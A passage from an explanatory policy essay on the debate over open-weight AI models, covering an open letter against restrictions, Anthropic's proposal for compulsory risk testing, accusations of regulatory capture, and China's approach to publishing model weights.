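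The signatories admit that developers cannot control published models, but argue that defenders need abilities comparable to attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The Fable 5 shutdown was a good example of such a failure. The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions", but they accept legal action against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models.

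Many signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Hugging Face, gain from open models. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft resells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, signed the following weekend. Their support is more surprising, but signing required little of them, because the letter doesn't ask anyone to publish anything.

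Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea but argued that the campaign had gone too far. Even if open models are too useful to ban, they can still need testing before release.

### Compulsory testing and regulatory capture

Anthropic did not sign. In the company's statement of 27 July, Amodei wrote that it had never called for a ban on open models, and he described those without dangerous abilities as "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping anyone dangerous, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

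He also asks for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against large-scale distillation, mainly to keep authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States. He asks as well for compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (an alignment risk is that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

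Amodei's statement does not specify what a model would have to do to pass. This matters for open developers because a fair test would include a closed model's filters and monitoring but leave out an open model's refusals. Two models with the same abilities could therefore get different results, and the open developer might be able to pass only by making the model less capable. For the strongest models, compulsory testing could amount to a ban on publishing the weights, even without a ban on open models as a category. That may be justified for a model that could help start an epidemic, but supporters of testing should acknowledge that they may be supporting such a ban.

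David Sacks regards Anthropic's proposals as regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to keep out competitors. In posts that Kahn quotes, Sacks said that "a DMV for AI" would leave developers queueing for approval while China imposed no such limits. The DMV, the American office that issues driving licences, is notorious for its queues. PPC Land also reports a source's claim that leading laboratories or their allies had approached the administration every few months with proposals to ban open models. The source named no laboratory, so we can infer little about Anthropic from this.

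Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and exempt smaller ones. This answers part of the charge, since an exemption protects a university or a small start-up, but not a well-funded company that publishes models almost as good as Anthropic's, the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear. But a government that can block releases can also use that power against Anthropic, as the June order had shown. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they must follow food-safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation can leave plenty of competition, but opening a restaurant costs much less than training a leading model.

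In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He still opposed a general pause. In December, Axios reported that Sacks had again called the plan regulatory capture.

### China's balance between openness and control

Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten it too.

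Companies in China must pass a security assessment and register a model with the government before offering it to the public, as Graylin and Rosenwasser point out, so Sacks's claim that China will impose no limits is too simple. More than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025. But the rules were written mainly for online services and their content. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focused much less on dangerous new abilities, so a company can meet the content requirements without showing what its model would do for a hacker abroad.

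In a speech on 17 July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for the country to "encourage open source and openness" and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them, though some people took the call for openness as a decision to keep publishing models whatever the risk. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

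China has good reasons to keep publishing open models. They bring its companies foreign users, investment and goodwill, and they undercut expensive American services. Webster adds that a shortage of chips makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve many customers while also training new models. Giving away the weights lets other people supply the computing power. American chip controls may therefore both slow Chinese developers down and encourage them to publish their models.

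Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the Chinese government's mind, because it already watches the domestic internet closely and running the best models takes very expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change it. The government could stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, so it evidently found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after Webster's article appeared.
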